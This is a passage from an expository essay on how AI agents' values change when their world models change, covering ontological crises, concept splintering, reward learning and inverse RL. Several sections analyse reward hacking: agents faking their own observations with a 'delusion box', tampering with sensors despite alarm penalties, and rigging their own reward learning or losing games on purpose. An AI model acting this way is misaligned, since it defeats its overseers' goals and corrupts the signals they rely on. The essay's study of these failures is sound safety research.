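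The smearing happens because the five-cell model has no boundary at 30 or 45 metres. Once the robot has averaged over the 36–48 metre cell, it can't tell which part of that cell it cared about. If each new model only splits the cells of the one before, as when 4 cells become 8 and then 24, the rule copies each utility unchanged and the sequence of models doesn't affect the result. Order matters when a model is better overall but loses some of the distinctions in the model it replaces. That seems common in science, where a new theory often redraws old categories instead of subdividing them.

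If the robot keeps adding cells one at a time, its values still settle down. Under the overlap rule, the utility of cell k in an n-cell corridor is a weighted average of the utilities of cells k−1 and k in the previous corridor, with weight (k−1)/(n−1) on cell k−1 and the rest on cell k. Going back one corridor is like removing a random ball from an urn with k−1 maroon and n−k brown balls. At four cells, three balls are left, and the valued third cell corresponds to two maroon and one brown. The utility of cell k is the chance that three balls drawn from the urn without replacement include exactly two maroon. For the fifth of six cells, with four maroon balls and one brown, this is 6/10, as in the table.

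As the cells get smaller, the utilities approach 3x²(1−x), where x is the distance along the corridor as a fraction of its length. The curve peaks at a utility of 4/9, 40 metres along. At 50 metres, where the original goal had no value, the utility is still about 0.35. If the robot had instead jumped straight to a very fine model, its utilities would also converge as the cells got smaller, but to a different limit, which is 1 at every point between 30 and 45 metres and 0 everywhere else.

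The robot could avoid this by keeping its first model and always translating from that, instead of from its latest translation. De Blanc suggests something similar for practical use, in which a programmer specifies a utility function on one concrete ontology and a procedure translates it to every other ontology in some family before the agent starts running. The models the agent passes through along the way then can't affect the result. But the programmer has to describe the whole family in advance, and the result still depends on which ontology they started with.

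### When several translations fit

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. The two corridor maps have 40 entries in total, while maps between two models with a million states each would have two trillion. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper, one commenter thought that choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature". Another asked why he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. The overall score treats the two models symmetrically because it includes both directions, but the paper gives no argument for choosing this divergence over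 other measures. De Blanc said he wanted to open the subject rather than close it, and the method seems a reasonable start.

Tao and colleagues define a less ad hoc distance between states of different models. They prove that an agent that carries its best plan from one model to another, using matched states and actions, loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest distance between matched states, where γ is the discount factor. But the distance depends on the rewards in both models, so it cannot provide the missing translation.

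A better search than hill-climbing could avoid the local optima and find the best map, but the best map can still be wrong, or fail to be unique. Suppose a robot has two rooms and can stay in one or cross to the other. Its model says that the lamp in room A is on 50.1% of the time and the lamp in room B 49.9%, and the robot values being in room A. It then re-estimates the lamps and gets the same two figures the other way round. The map with the best possible score, zero, now matches the old room A with the new room B, so a correction of 0.2 percentage points moves all the value to the other room. If the lamps had been more alike, a smaller correction would have done the same. This seriously violates the intent of the third requirement, if not its wording, because the two models are identical in structure.

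Hill-climbing would do better if it started from the map that sends each room to itself. Every small change to that map worsens the score, so the search would stop there. If both lamps are on exactly half the time, the two maps score equally well, and the structure of the models gives no reason to prefer either.

Some concepts are safer than this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of whatever hidden variable another agent, Bob, uses. They assume that both agents predict the same observations, and that each agent's hidden variable fully explains the connection between two parts of those observations. They prove that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her variable can also be worked out from either part alone. This condition is necessary because Bob's hidden variable might be the first part itself,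 or the second. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks give no further information about each other. So there is some reason to expect de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent to find temperature again in a new ontology. The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor, because it requires both models to predict the same observations. The robot abandons the four-cell model because it predicts that three steps will cross the corridor, when crossing actually takes four. Many of the changes that unsettle values are corrections like this one, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

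### An agent that never leaves its ontology

Some critics of de Blanc's set-up argue that a well-designed agent would never face the crisis. In the textbook picture, a rational agent starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis it will ever consider and a utility for every possibility those hypotheses allow. It never abandons its original ontology, so it never has to translate its values into a new one. On this view, the robot should have begun with some probability for every corridor length and a utility for each cell in each corridor. Its values would then be trivially continuous, path independent and convergent, because they would never change.

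This is correct about such agents, but the problem remains. If the prior covers corridors of every length, whoever wrote the utility function has already decided what the third cell of a four-cell corridor corresponds to in a five-cell one. If the prior is too narrow, the agent has to explain the world in the wrong terms. A robot that can only consider four-cell corridors with slippery floors would attribute the extra step to a slip. It would still reach the right-hand end, which it can see, but a goal at the third cell would no longer refer to any particular place.

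The hypothetical diamond-maker that attributes quantum evidence to a giant classical computer is an agent of this kind. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks has the same effect on behaviour as giving all such universes the same utility. So the agent acts as if it cared only about diamonds made of fundamental, indivisible carbon atoms. Its utility function has not changed, but its designers would say its goal has gone badly wrong. Whether a fixed ontology keeps values stable therefore depends on whether "values" means the utility function or the things in the world it ends up favouring.

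### Values defined on observations

The robot's two models share the same sensor and motor symbols, so one could define its values on these alone. AIXI does this with a reward channel, and researchers have extended the idea to richer goals. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), the utility function takes the agent's complete sequence of perceptions as input. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy exists. One must still decide how to interpret those of AIXI's hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. If one reads this as a chance of death, the utility function must assign a value to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read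 it as ignorance about what comes next.

The main argument against such goals is that an agent can satisfy them by warming the thermometer instead of the room. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* makes this precise by adding a "delusion box" to the environment, which lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2−r), which is two thirds when r is ½. Agents that seek a particular observation, or that seek to predict their observations, also use the box. Of the four kinds of agent the paper considers, only the one that seeks knowledge does not use it, because a faked observation teaches it nothing about the world.

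Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from the state of that model. In one example, an agent earns utility by matching a variable that it can't observe directly. It declines to tamper with its sensors, because tampering would make its estimate of that variable less accurate and so lower its expected utility. This approach avoids the delusion box but brings back the problem of translation, because the designer has to describe what the agent should value, for instance "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model. The agent then looks for something in the model that fits the description. Hibbard acknowledges that the match may change as the agent keeps learning, and that there may be no match at all.

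*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* assigns rewards to states, but distinguishes states only by what the agent would observe after each possible series of actions. A reward defined this way has a value in every ontology, and some experiment would always estimate it without bias. An agent with such a reward cannot care about anything that could never make an observable difference, such as which of two rooms with identical lamps it is in. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect de Blanc's translation to produce rewards of this kind.

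For the corridor, the designer would have to choose the experiment. "The third cell" could mean the cell from which the robot reaches the left-hand end in two steps, or the cell from which it reaches the right-hand end in one. In a four-cell corridor these are the same cell, so nothing in the robot's experience there could show which one the designer meant. In a five-cell corridor they are different cells, the third and the fourth.

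## A valued concept that splits in two

Many everyday concepts are like the robot's third cell, in that several descriptions pick out the same thing until circumstances change. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain went along with it. Heart transplants broke that link. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for the "deaths" they cause. The usual definition is now brain death, and a technology that could repair brains would force another change.

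Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, calls this splintering. A concept or reward splinters when the features it relied on stop occurring together, so that it no longer has a definite meaning. He calls extending the old concept to the new cases "concept extrapolation". Franklin and colleagues hold that every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each is a bundle of features that happen to occur together.

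### When a reward survives a refinement

Armstrong describes a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. A feature is anything the model can record. An environment is a combination of feature values that the model covers. Q gives the probability of some features given others. In the ideal gas model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and Q fixes any one of them given the other three.

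A model M* refines M if it covers at least the same environments and does at least as well on them, by some standard such as accuracy or simplicity. There is then a map q from some of the new environments onto all of the old ones, and q can map several new environments to the same old one. The van der Waals model, for example, adds the volume that a mole of the gas's own molecules takes up. "A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" then becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and q maps all of these to the one old environment. De Blanc's map also runs from new to old, but it is defined on every new state and can divide a new state between several old ones.

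To carry a reward R over to the new model, the agent needs a reward R* with R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every new environment e* that has an old counterpart. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R. Splitting an environment therefore never makes a reward ambiguous by itself. If the old reward counted litres of gas, R* must give oxygen and nitrogen equal value per litre. This seems too strict for some discoveries. For example, the arborist, who prefers the seeds to the rind, would have to value both ways of sharing the orange equally. Armstrong's final definition requires approximate equality, which helps only when the differences are small.

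Ambiguity comes from new environments that have no old counterpart. Armstrong borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which every object is either a "rube" or a "blegg". Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and stay dark at night. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow. Suppose a reward counts red objects, and the agent then learns to detect shape, texture and glow. It could now count red, cubic, smooth or dark objects, or use any weighted mix whose weights add up to 1, and get the same total. Even a reward that subtracts 1 for red and adds 1 for cubic, ½ for smooth and ½ for dark gives every rube 1 and every blegg 0. The choice matters once the agent meets a furry red cube, which counts as a red object but not as a smooth one.

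Some refactorings are silly, such as counting every red object except one particular cube. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which someone could define simply from the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if two natural refactorings of it differ substantially. He leaves "simply" and "substantially" open. Read literally, his definition implies that values are not continuous, because one furry red cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to splinter the reward, however small the change in probabilities. An agent loses little by choosing the wrong refactoring while such objects are rare, but it could lose a lot if it can manufacture them.

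Armstrong's main human example is honour. The word has covered reputation, chastity, a code of conduct, vengeance and nobility of soul, and people in strong honour cultures probably felt that it named a single thing. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, and asks what advice we should give Homer. Telling him to use our concepts would not help much, since ours will split too. Armstrong expects this to happen to happiness, which today goes along with having friends, a sense of identity and a continuous stream of experience. An AI might create worlds where these no longer occur together.

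### One transition at a time

Many formal approaches have an agent approximate a perfect model. AIXI, for instance, considers every computable hypothesis from the start. Armstrong thinks researchers should instead study the step from one imperfect model to the next. He argues that no moral theory is complete enough for a machine to approximate, whether philosophers hope to discover such a theory or to construct one. People manage with partial rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as an improvement. Many tasks also need only a few of these steps. A sorting robot doesn't need a full theory of bleggs if workers remove the odd objects first.

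His other main argument is that the perfect-model approach doesn't identify when the danger arises. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability between programs, as it does after any observation, and nothing in the calculation marks the event as unusual. An agent that checks for splintering would know when to be cautious or ask for help.

The main objection to this method is that it has no fixed target, so the agent's final values may depend on the order of the steps. Armstrong's formalism contains an example. Suppose that in training all red objects are cubes and all cubes are red, but elsewhere the two features vary independently. An agent that can see only colour when it leaves training goes on counting red objects even after it learns to see shape. If it learns to see shape before it leaves, it ends with the same world model but cannot tell whether to count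 red objects or cubes. Armstrong's remedy is to translate directly from the training environment every time, much like the robot that always goes back to its first model of the corridor.

The order of learning can matter even more if the agent settles each conflict as it arises. In a made-up example, an agent values bleggs, which so far have always been blue, egg-shaped and full of vanadium. At first it can detect only colour. When features conflict, it favours whichever one it favoured in an earlier conflict, or the newly measured one if it has favoured neither. Both parts of this rule are fairly sensible, since courts follow precedent and a new measurement is sometimes closer to what people cared about, as brain activity was in the case of death. The agent's world now contains two odd objects, a blue cube containing vanadium and a blue egg containing palladium.

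| | First conflict | Second conflict | What it ends up valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures shape first | The cube is blue but not an egg. Shape wins. | The egg contains palladium. Shape wins again. | Eggs, including the palladium one |
| Measures metal first | The egg is blue but contains palladium. Metal wins. | The vanadium object is a cube. Metal wins again. | Vanadium objects, including the cube |

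Both agents end up knowing the same facts about the two objects, but they disagree about both. Each agent's values converge because no later conflict can overturn the result of the first, but that result depends on which instrument the agent acquired first.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, Armstrong discussed the problem of a missing target. He wants extrapolation to be "Bayesian in retrospect", meaning that an agent could look back and describe its history as gathering evidence about values it had all along. Each blegg agent passes this test, because the first could conclude that bleggs were always defined by shape and the second that they were always defined by metal. But the test doesn't rule out order dependence. The agents started out identical and learned the same facts, so no single set of starting beliefs explains both histories.

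Armstrong accepts that there is no "true essence of human value" to aim at. Some concepts have one clear successor, as inertial mass does in relativity. Others have several, as when the old idea of heat led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of how warmth feels. Legal equality grew out of people's scattered and inconsistent feelings about fairness, and he thinks that rebuilding from those feelings might produce something quite different. He aims for any one of a family of acceptable outcomes, so dependence on the order of learning is a serious objection only if some orders lead outside that family.

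As a safeguard, he suggests mixing the candidate values conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms, so that the agent neglects none of them. He calls this a placeholder, and the blegg example shows why it needs care. Suppose an agent maximises log(number of eggs) + log(number of vanadium objects). A palladium egg and a vanadium cube cost one coin each, and a real blegg costs three. With 300 coins, the agent could make 100 bleggs, but it does better by making 150 palladium eggs, 150 vanadium cubes and no bleggs. If a blegg cost less than two coins, the agent would make only bleggs.

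Filan raises a different objection. The Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new record length almost every day, so one could extend any value either as usual or with its sign reversed once the chain reaches some length, and the two extensions would then cancel when mixed. Armstrong replies that people's preferences give no hint of such reversals, and that we should ignore them as we ignore the theory that emeralds will turn blue next year. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a prior judgment about which extensions are natural, and Armstrong's approach was supposed to need less of that judgment than the search for a perfect model.

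### Rewards that refer only to sensors

Koen Holtman, who has debated splintering with Armstrong, proposes preventing it by design. The reward should refer only to symbols that survive every refinement, which in practice means the readings of sensors wired to the agent's computer and the commands it sends to its actuators. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) requires that, after any action, the sensor readings extracted from the agent's model approximately match those extracted from the real world. The reward depends only on the readings extracted from the model, so the rest of the model can change freely and even be nearly a black box. Because the reward never needs translating, the order of refinements cannot affect it.

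The drawback, as in the thermometer example, is that the agent may tamper with its sensor or with the computer that receives the reading. In Holtman's example, an agent's reward is the number of paperclips that a sensor reports. If that number could be as large as 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even a 1% chance of successful tampering would be very attractive. Holtman would cap the reward at, say, 5,000 per step, which limits the total gain from tampering to some amount B. He would also put burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer, and penalize the agent by 200 times B for setting them off. A plan with a 99% chance of evading the alarms then has an expected penalty of at least 2B, which is more than it could gain. Holtman acknowledges that this works only if the agent's model of the alarms is accurate enough.

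For bleggs, the proposal means rewarding the agent for signals from a blegg detector. In Armstrong's terms, "this is a blegg" and "the detector reports a blegg" are two features that coincided in training, and Holtman chooses the second in advance. If the detector is a camera that checks colour, the reward will never splinter, but the agent will keep collecting blue cubes even if they lack the vanadium people wanted.

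### Can a refinement be neutral about value?

Both approaches assume that an agent first learns a new distinction and then decides what to value. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that these steps are harder to separate. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist who rejects the dietary laws. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?", and this can change what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former religious life, because some of a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities.

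On this view, most human refinements are not neutral, because a new distinction also changes which questions a person asks. The blegg agents' values depended on which feature they measured first, and what people look at first often depends partly on what they care about. Aronowitz allows exceptions for some artificial agents, such as a maze-walking robot whose engineer fixes its reward and then picks the most useful set of states for it. Those states merely reflect the reward. Her argument also excludes ideal agents. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a coarse possibility is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts, so dividing it more finely doesn't change its value.

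Aronowitz's evidence that people divide possibilities differently is stronger than her evidence that these divisions are values. Gerwien and von Stutterheim found in 2018 that French speakers tended to mark a new event in a video when a moving person changed direction, while German speakers did not. This difference matches how the two languages use verbs of motion and need not reflect anything the viewers care about. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's past values survive in their present divisions. Hamza, another of her examples, wants to protect birds but compares windows by number of panes, when the visibility of the coating matters much more. She would call him ambivalent if he did this consistently. One could equally say that he cares about birds but plans badly, in which case learning to ask about coatings would change only his instrumental values. Masha is a stronger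 case, because her question serves no purpose that she still accepts.

If Aronowitz is right, comparing utilities before and after a change of model misses part of the change in values. Masha's explicit values may have switched quickly when she lost her faith, while the values in her planning habits changed much more slowly.

### Experiments since 2022

Armstrong told Filan that his formalism might be useful only as a thinking tool, and that how easily values extrapolate is more an experimental question than a theoretical one. Most experiments since then have involved a single split between two features. They test whether a machine can find the concepts that could replace the original, but do not settle how the order of learning affects the result.

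In one early example, a program trains on pictures of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could use any curve of either digit. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures determine which features are worth separating. If they show a zero above a one, the program should separate top from bottom, while pictures that mix the left and right halves of digits call for a different split. So the concepts an agent considers as successors to the original one depend on what it happens to encounter.

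Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested the idea on a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. A standard agent found it in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels, barely better than the 55.5% for a program that only moved right. Their own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person picked the right goal by choosing between two images, and after further training on it the agent found the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human help, reached 65.4%. Armstrong and colleagues present the problem as solved, which seems too strong. They give no figure for an agent trained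 on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from the wrong goal rather than from monsters and lava.

The method, called ACE, is one of several that train multiple classifiers to agree on the labelled examples and disagree on unlabelled ones. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the performance of earlier methods of this kind can drop sharply when the unlabelled examples don't suit the method, and that adding more classifiers does not fix this.

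Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address part of the problem in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method trains two classifiers to disagree more confidently, but only on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. The user has to set a minimum for how often the two features conflict. With the minimum at 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the features conflicted in 10% of examples. With the minimum at 50%, it did best when they conflicted in at least 50% of examples, but poorly when they conflicted less often. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case neither candidate is the concept people wanted.

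They also tried ACE on a problem like Holtman's paperclip counter, in which a program must tell outcomes that are really good from ones that only look good because the measurements were tampered with. On one of two benchmarks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks directly for evidence of tampering. On the other, ACE clearly beat the simpler methods but did not beat the tampering-detection method. Unlike the other methods, ACE did not use the untrusted measurements.

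## Agents that learn what to value while they act

The blegg agents ended up with different values because each agent's rule settled a question that previously had no answer. People often see their own values differently. Someone who watches many films and finds that they like thrillers will probably say they always liked them but hadn't known it. If values are fixed facts like this, learning about them is ordinary learning, and the order of the evidence should not affect the result.

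### Values as a fixed unknown

Suppose an agent is sure that its true utility function is one of U₁, U₂, …, Uₖ, and gives each a probability. Its estimate of the value of a state s is the average

V(s) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ) Uᵢ(s).

Evidence changes the probabilities of the candidates but not the candidates themselves. For example, suppose a film-goer thinks thrillers are equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to them, so the expected value V is 0.5. They expect to enjoy a given thriller with probability 0.8 if thrillers are worth 1 and 0.3 if they are worth 0. If they enjoy the next one, V rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. If they don't, it falls to 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22. They have a 55% chance of enjoying it, so the average of V after the film is 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.22, or 0.5, the same as before.

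If an agent updates by conditioning, its present estimate equals the average of the estimates it might have after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property holds because an agent that expected its estimate to rise would already have a reason to raise it.

If the utilities lie between 0 and 1, the estimates converge with probability 1, by Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem. The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to at most the variance of the unknown value, which cannot exceed ¼. The estimates cannot drift slowly forever, as when a weight climbs for a long time and then descends for longer, because anyone who knew the pattern could predict the next step. The final estimate also doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. A film-goer who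 enjoys one thriller and dislikes another ends at 0.16/0.37, about 0.43, whichever came first.

The argument assumes that the true utility function is among the candidates and that the agent is right about how the evidence depends on it. If the film-goer's figures of 0.8 and 0.3 are wrong, the estimate is a martingale only under their own probabilities, and an outsider may see it move steadily in one direction. The argument also assumes that the agent learns its evidence with certainty, since Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence can make order matter. Finally, the evidence must separate the candidates, or two people with different starting probabilities may never agree.

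The agent's choices can also make the order of learning matter again. Suppose the film-goer dislikes the first thriller, lowers their estimate for thrillers to 0.22, and switches for good to comedies, which they know are worth 0.4. Their estimate for thrillers has converged, but possibly to the wrong number, and a better first film might have led them to the right one.

Convergence alone is also weak evidence that there was a fixed value to find. Pólya's urn starts with one maroon ball and one of another colour, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. The share of maroon balls is a bounded martingale, so it converges. After every draw, it also equals the estimate that a Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely would make of an unknown coin's bias from the same record. A single record of draws therefore can't show whether the limit was fixed in advance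 or created by the draws. Showing this requires repeating the process from the start, because two people tossing the same coin will approach the same number, while two urns will almost surely approach different ones.

### Learning that the agent can steer

The most important assumption is that the agent's actions affect only what it finds out about its values, not what those values are. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens without this assumption. The agent takes actions and receives observations, which together form a history h. A learning process ρ gives each complete history a probability distribution P(R | h, ρ) over reward functions R. This definition covers almost any way of acquiring a goal, including ones with no correct answer.

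A process is uninfluenceable if the environment settles which reward function is right, perhaps with some element of chance, and the agent only infers which environment it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

Here μ is an environment, ξ is the agent's prior over environments, and η is the rule that connects environments to reward functions. This formalizes the fixed-unknown view. A process is unriggable if its expected reward function, averaged over the agent's possible histories, is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and its expected reward function is a martingale under every policy.

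Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor one pays 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | None, because either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
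| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

In the middle case, there is a world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If her answer makes banking certainly right, then by the same reasoning his answer makes being a doctor certainly right. Both cannot hold, so the child is not learning a fact about the world, even though the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. In that world the first parent the child asks determines the final value, so unriggability does not imply path independence.

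A riggable process can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him yields 1, so the child asks her. Yet the history without the penalty scores higher under both reward functions. The child gives up reward by the standard of every goal it might acquire, in order to acquire the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does make it. A particular riggable agent may still not sacrifice reward, since the relabelling may not match the goals it actually has.

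Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose.

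The researchers also trained agents in a small grid. The money lay one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step took 0.1 off the score. The mother's answer was defined as the correct one. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them, stayed undecided and went for the money. This scored 4.9 by its own half-and-half goal but −0.1 by the correct standard, by which going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer, and scored 2.45 on average by the correct standard, compared with 5.0 for an agent that always went by the mother's answer.

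That better agent used Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, which defines the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned by following some fixed default policy. The agent's real actions then can't change which reward is correct, so any process becomes uninfluenceable. But someone has to choose the default policy, and that choice also settles any disagreement between the parents. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that almost any process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so the remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance.

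These failures depend on the agent judging each plan by the reward function it will have afterwards. If the child instead judged plans using its current uncertainty about the two careers, it would see the mother's penalty as a pure loss. It would then have less reason to manipulate its education, but it might also have less reason to seek one.

### When learning one's own values pays

An agent that trusts its future judgment has a reason to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility if its acts don't affect the probabilities of the states it is learning about. London and Mohseni extend this to agents that are unsure what they value. They use the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a utility. An agent refines an act A by splitting it into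 two more specific acts that it had not considered. Before refining A, it has a probability distribution over the utilities u₁ and u₂ and the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that it will give the new acts.

Their theorem has two main conditions. The Refinement Reflection Principle requires that the agent's current utility for the act equal its expected utility for the act after refinement:

U(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂)].

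This is the martingale property again, now as a requirement of rationality. The other condition, refinement uncertainty, requires a continuous distribution over the results, so that the two finer acts have zero probability of being equal in value. Under these conditions, refining the agent's best act strictly raises the expected utility of the best act available, because the coarse act was worth a weighted average of the two finer ones and the agent can now pick the better. For example, if the two finer acts are equally probable and their utilities u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the coarse act is worth ½ and the better finer act is worth ⅔ on average.

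The agent gains in this way only if it can choose between the finer acts. A patient who learns that a treatment comes in a good and a bad version, but can't choose which one they get, gains nothing. Thinking also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement carries a fixed penalty and the expected gains shrink toward zero, the agent should stop once the next expected gain is smaller than the penalty. Its values would then settle because further thought was no longer worthwhile, even though it might still have plenty to learn.

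They also apply the idea to conflict. A person torn between honesty and compassion may find a finer option that does best on both, and so never have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, refinement by one player raises both players' expected payoffs at the best equilibrium, if the changes in their payoffs are independent. Refinement can also create worse equilibria, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

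London and Mohseni's argument depends mostly on the reflection principle, which they assume. The principle fits someone who thinks carefully about how to share an orange, but not someone who expects an evening with a persuasive salesman to raise their opinion of the product. London and Mohseni therefore limit their claims to cases where an agent makes a commitment it already endorses more precise, and set aside experiences that transform the agent.

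### Inferring values from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what somebody else values by watching what they do. This requires a model of how values produce behaviour, including what the person's actions lead to. Such models always contain errors, so the task is a direct test of continuity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough for a mostly accurate inference, or whether a slight error can make the inference badly wrong.

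*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which they published earlier that year, has discouraging results. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if either the assumed discount rate or the assumed probabilities of moving between states are even slightly wrong, the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is closer than 0.5 to the true one.

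For example, suppose that an action leads to outcome X with probability 0.51 and to outcome Y otherwise. One person loses 1 from either outcome. Another loses 99 from X and gains 101 from Y. The action has an expected value of −1 for both, so they behave identically if they are otherwise alike. An observer who thinks the probability of X is 0.50 calculates an expected value of −1 for the first person and +1 for the second. An error of one percentage point reverses the sign for the second person, and a smaller error could do the same if the rewards were larger.

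Few people have rewards that large and that finely balanced, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis. One bad pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if inference works for most others. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. So the theorems show that continuity can fail, but not how often. Excluding extreme rewards might restore continuity, but only helps if the person's actual reward function isn't one of those excluded.

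In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) study the set of all reward functions between −1 and 1 that would make the observed behaviour optimal over a fixed number of steps. This set changes smoothly with the model, at a bounded rate. But it always includes complete indifference, which explains any behaviour, so its stability doesn't settle what the person wants. The smoothness disappears when they require the reward to depend only on the state. In a simplified version of their example, a person chooses a gamble between two prizes over a fair coin toss for the same prizes. If the gamble gives the first prize with probability 50.1%, we infer that the person prefers that prize or is indifferent. If the probability is 49.9%, we infer that the person prefers the second prize or is indifferent. The same problem arose for the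 robot with two lamps.

Errors in the inferred reward matter less to a program that only has to perform the same task. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove a bound on the program's loss of performance that depends on the distance between the two models of the environment. Like the simulation lemma, this result shows that the success of plans changes continuously with the model, but leaves open whether the values behind them do too.

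The people a program observes may still be learning what they like, as when a recommendation system serves a user who is working out their taste in films. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. If the user's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, an observer can do nearly as well by predicting that the user's latest choice is the best one. But under that condition alone, no method is guaranteed to recover how much the user values each option. Recovery becomes possible if the user's choices follow a known formula, in which better-looking options are exponentially more likely, and if the user's estimates converge to the truth fast enough. These results all assume that there is a true reward function for the user to find.

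### Is there anything fixed to learn?

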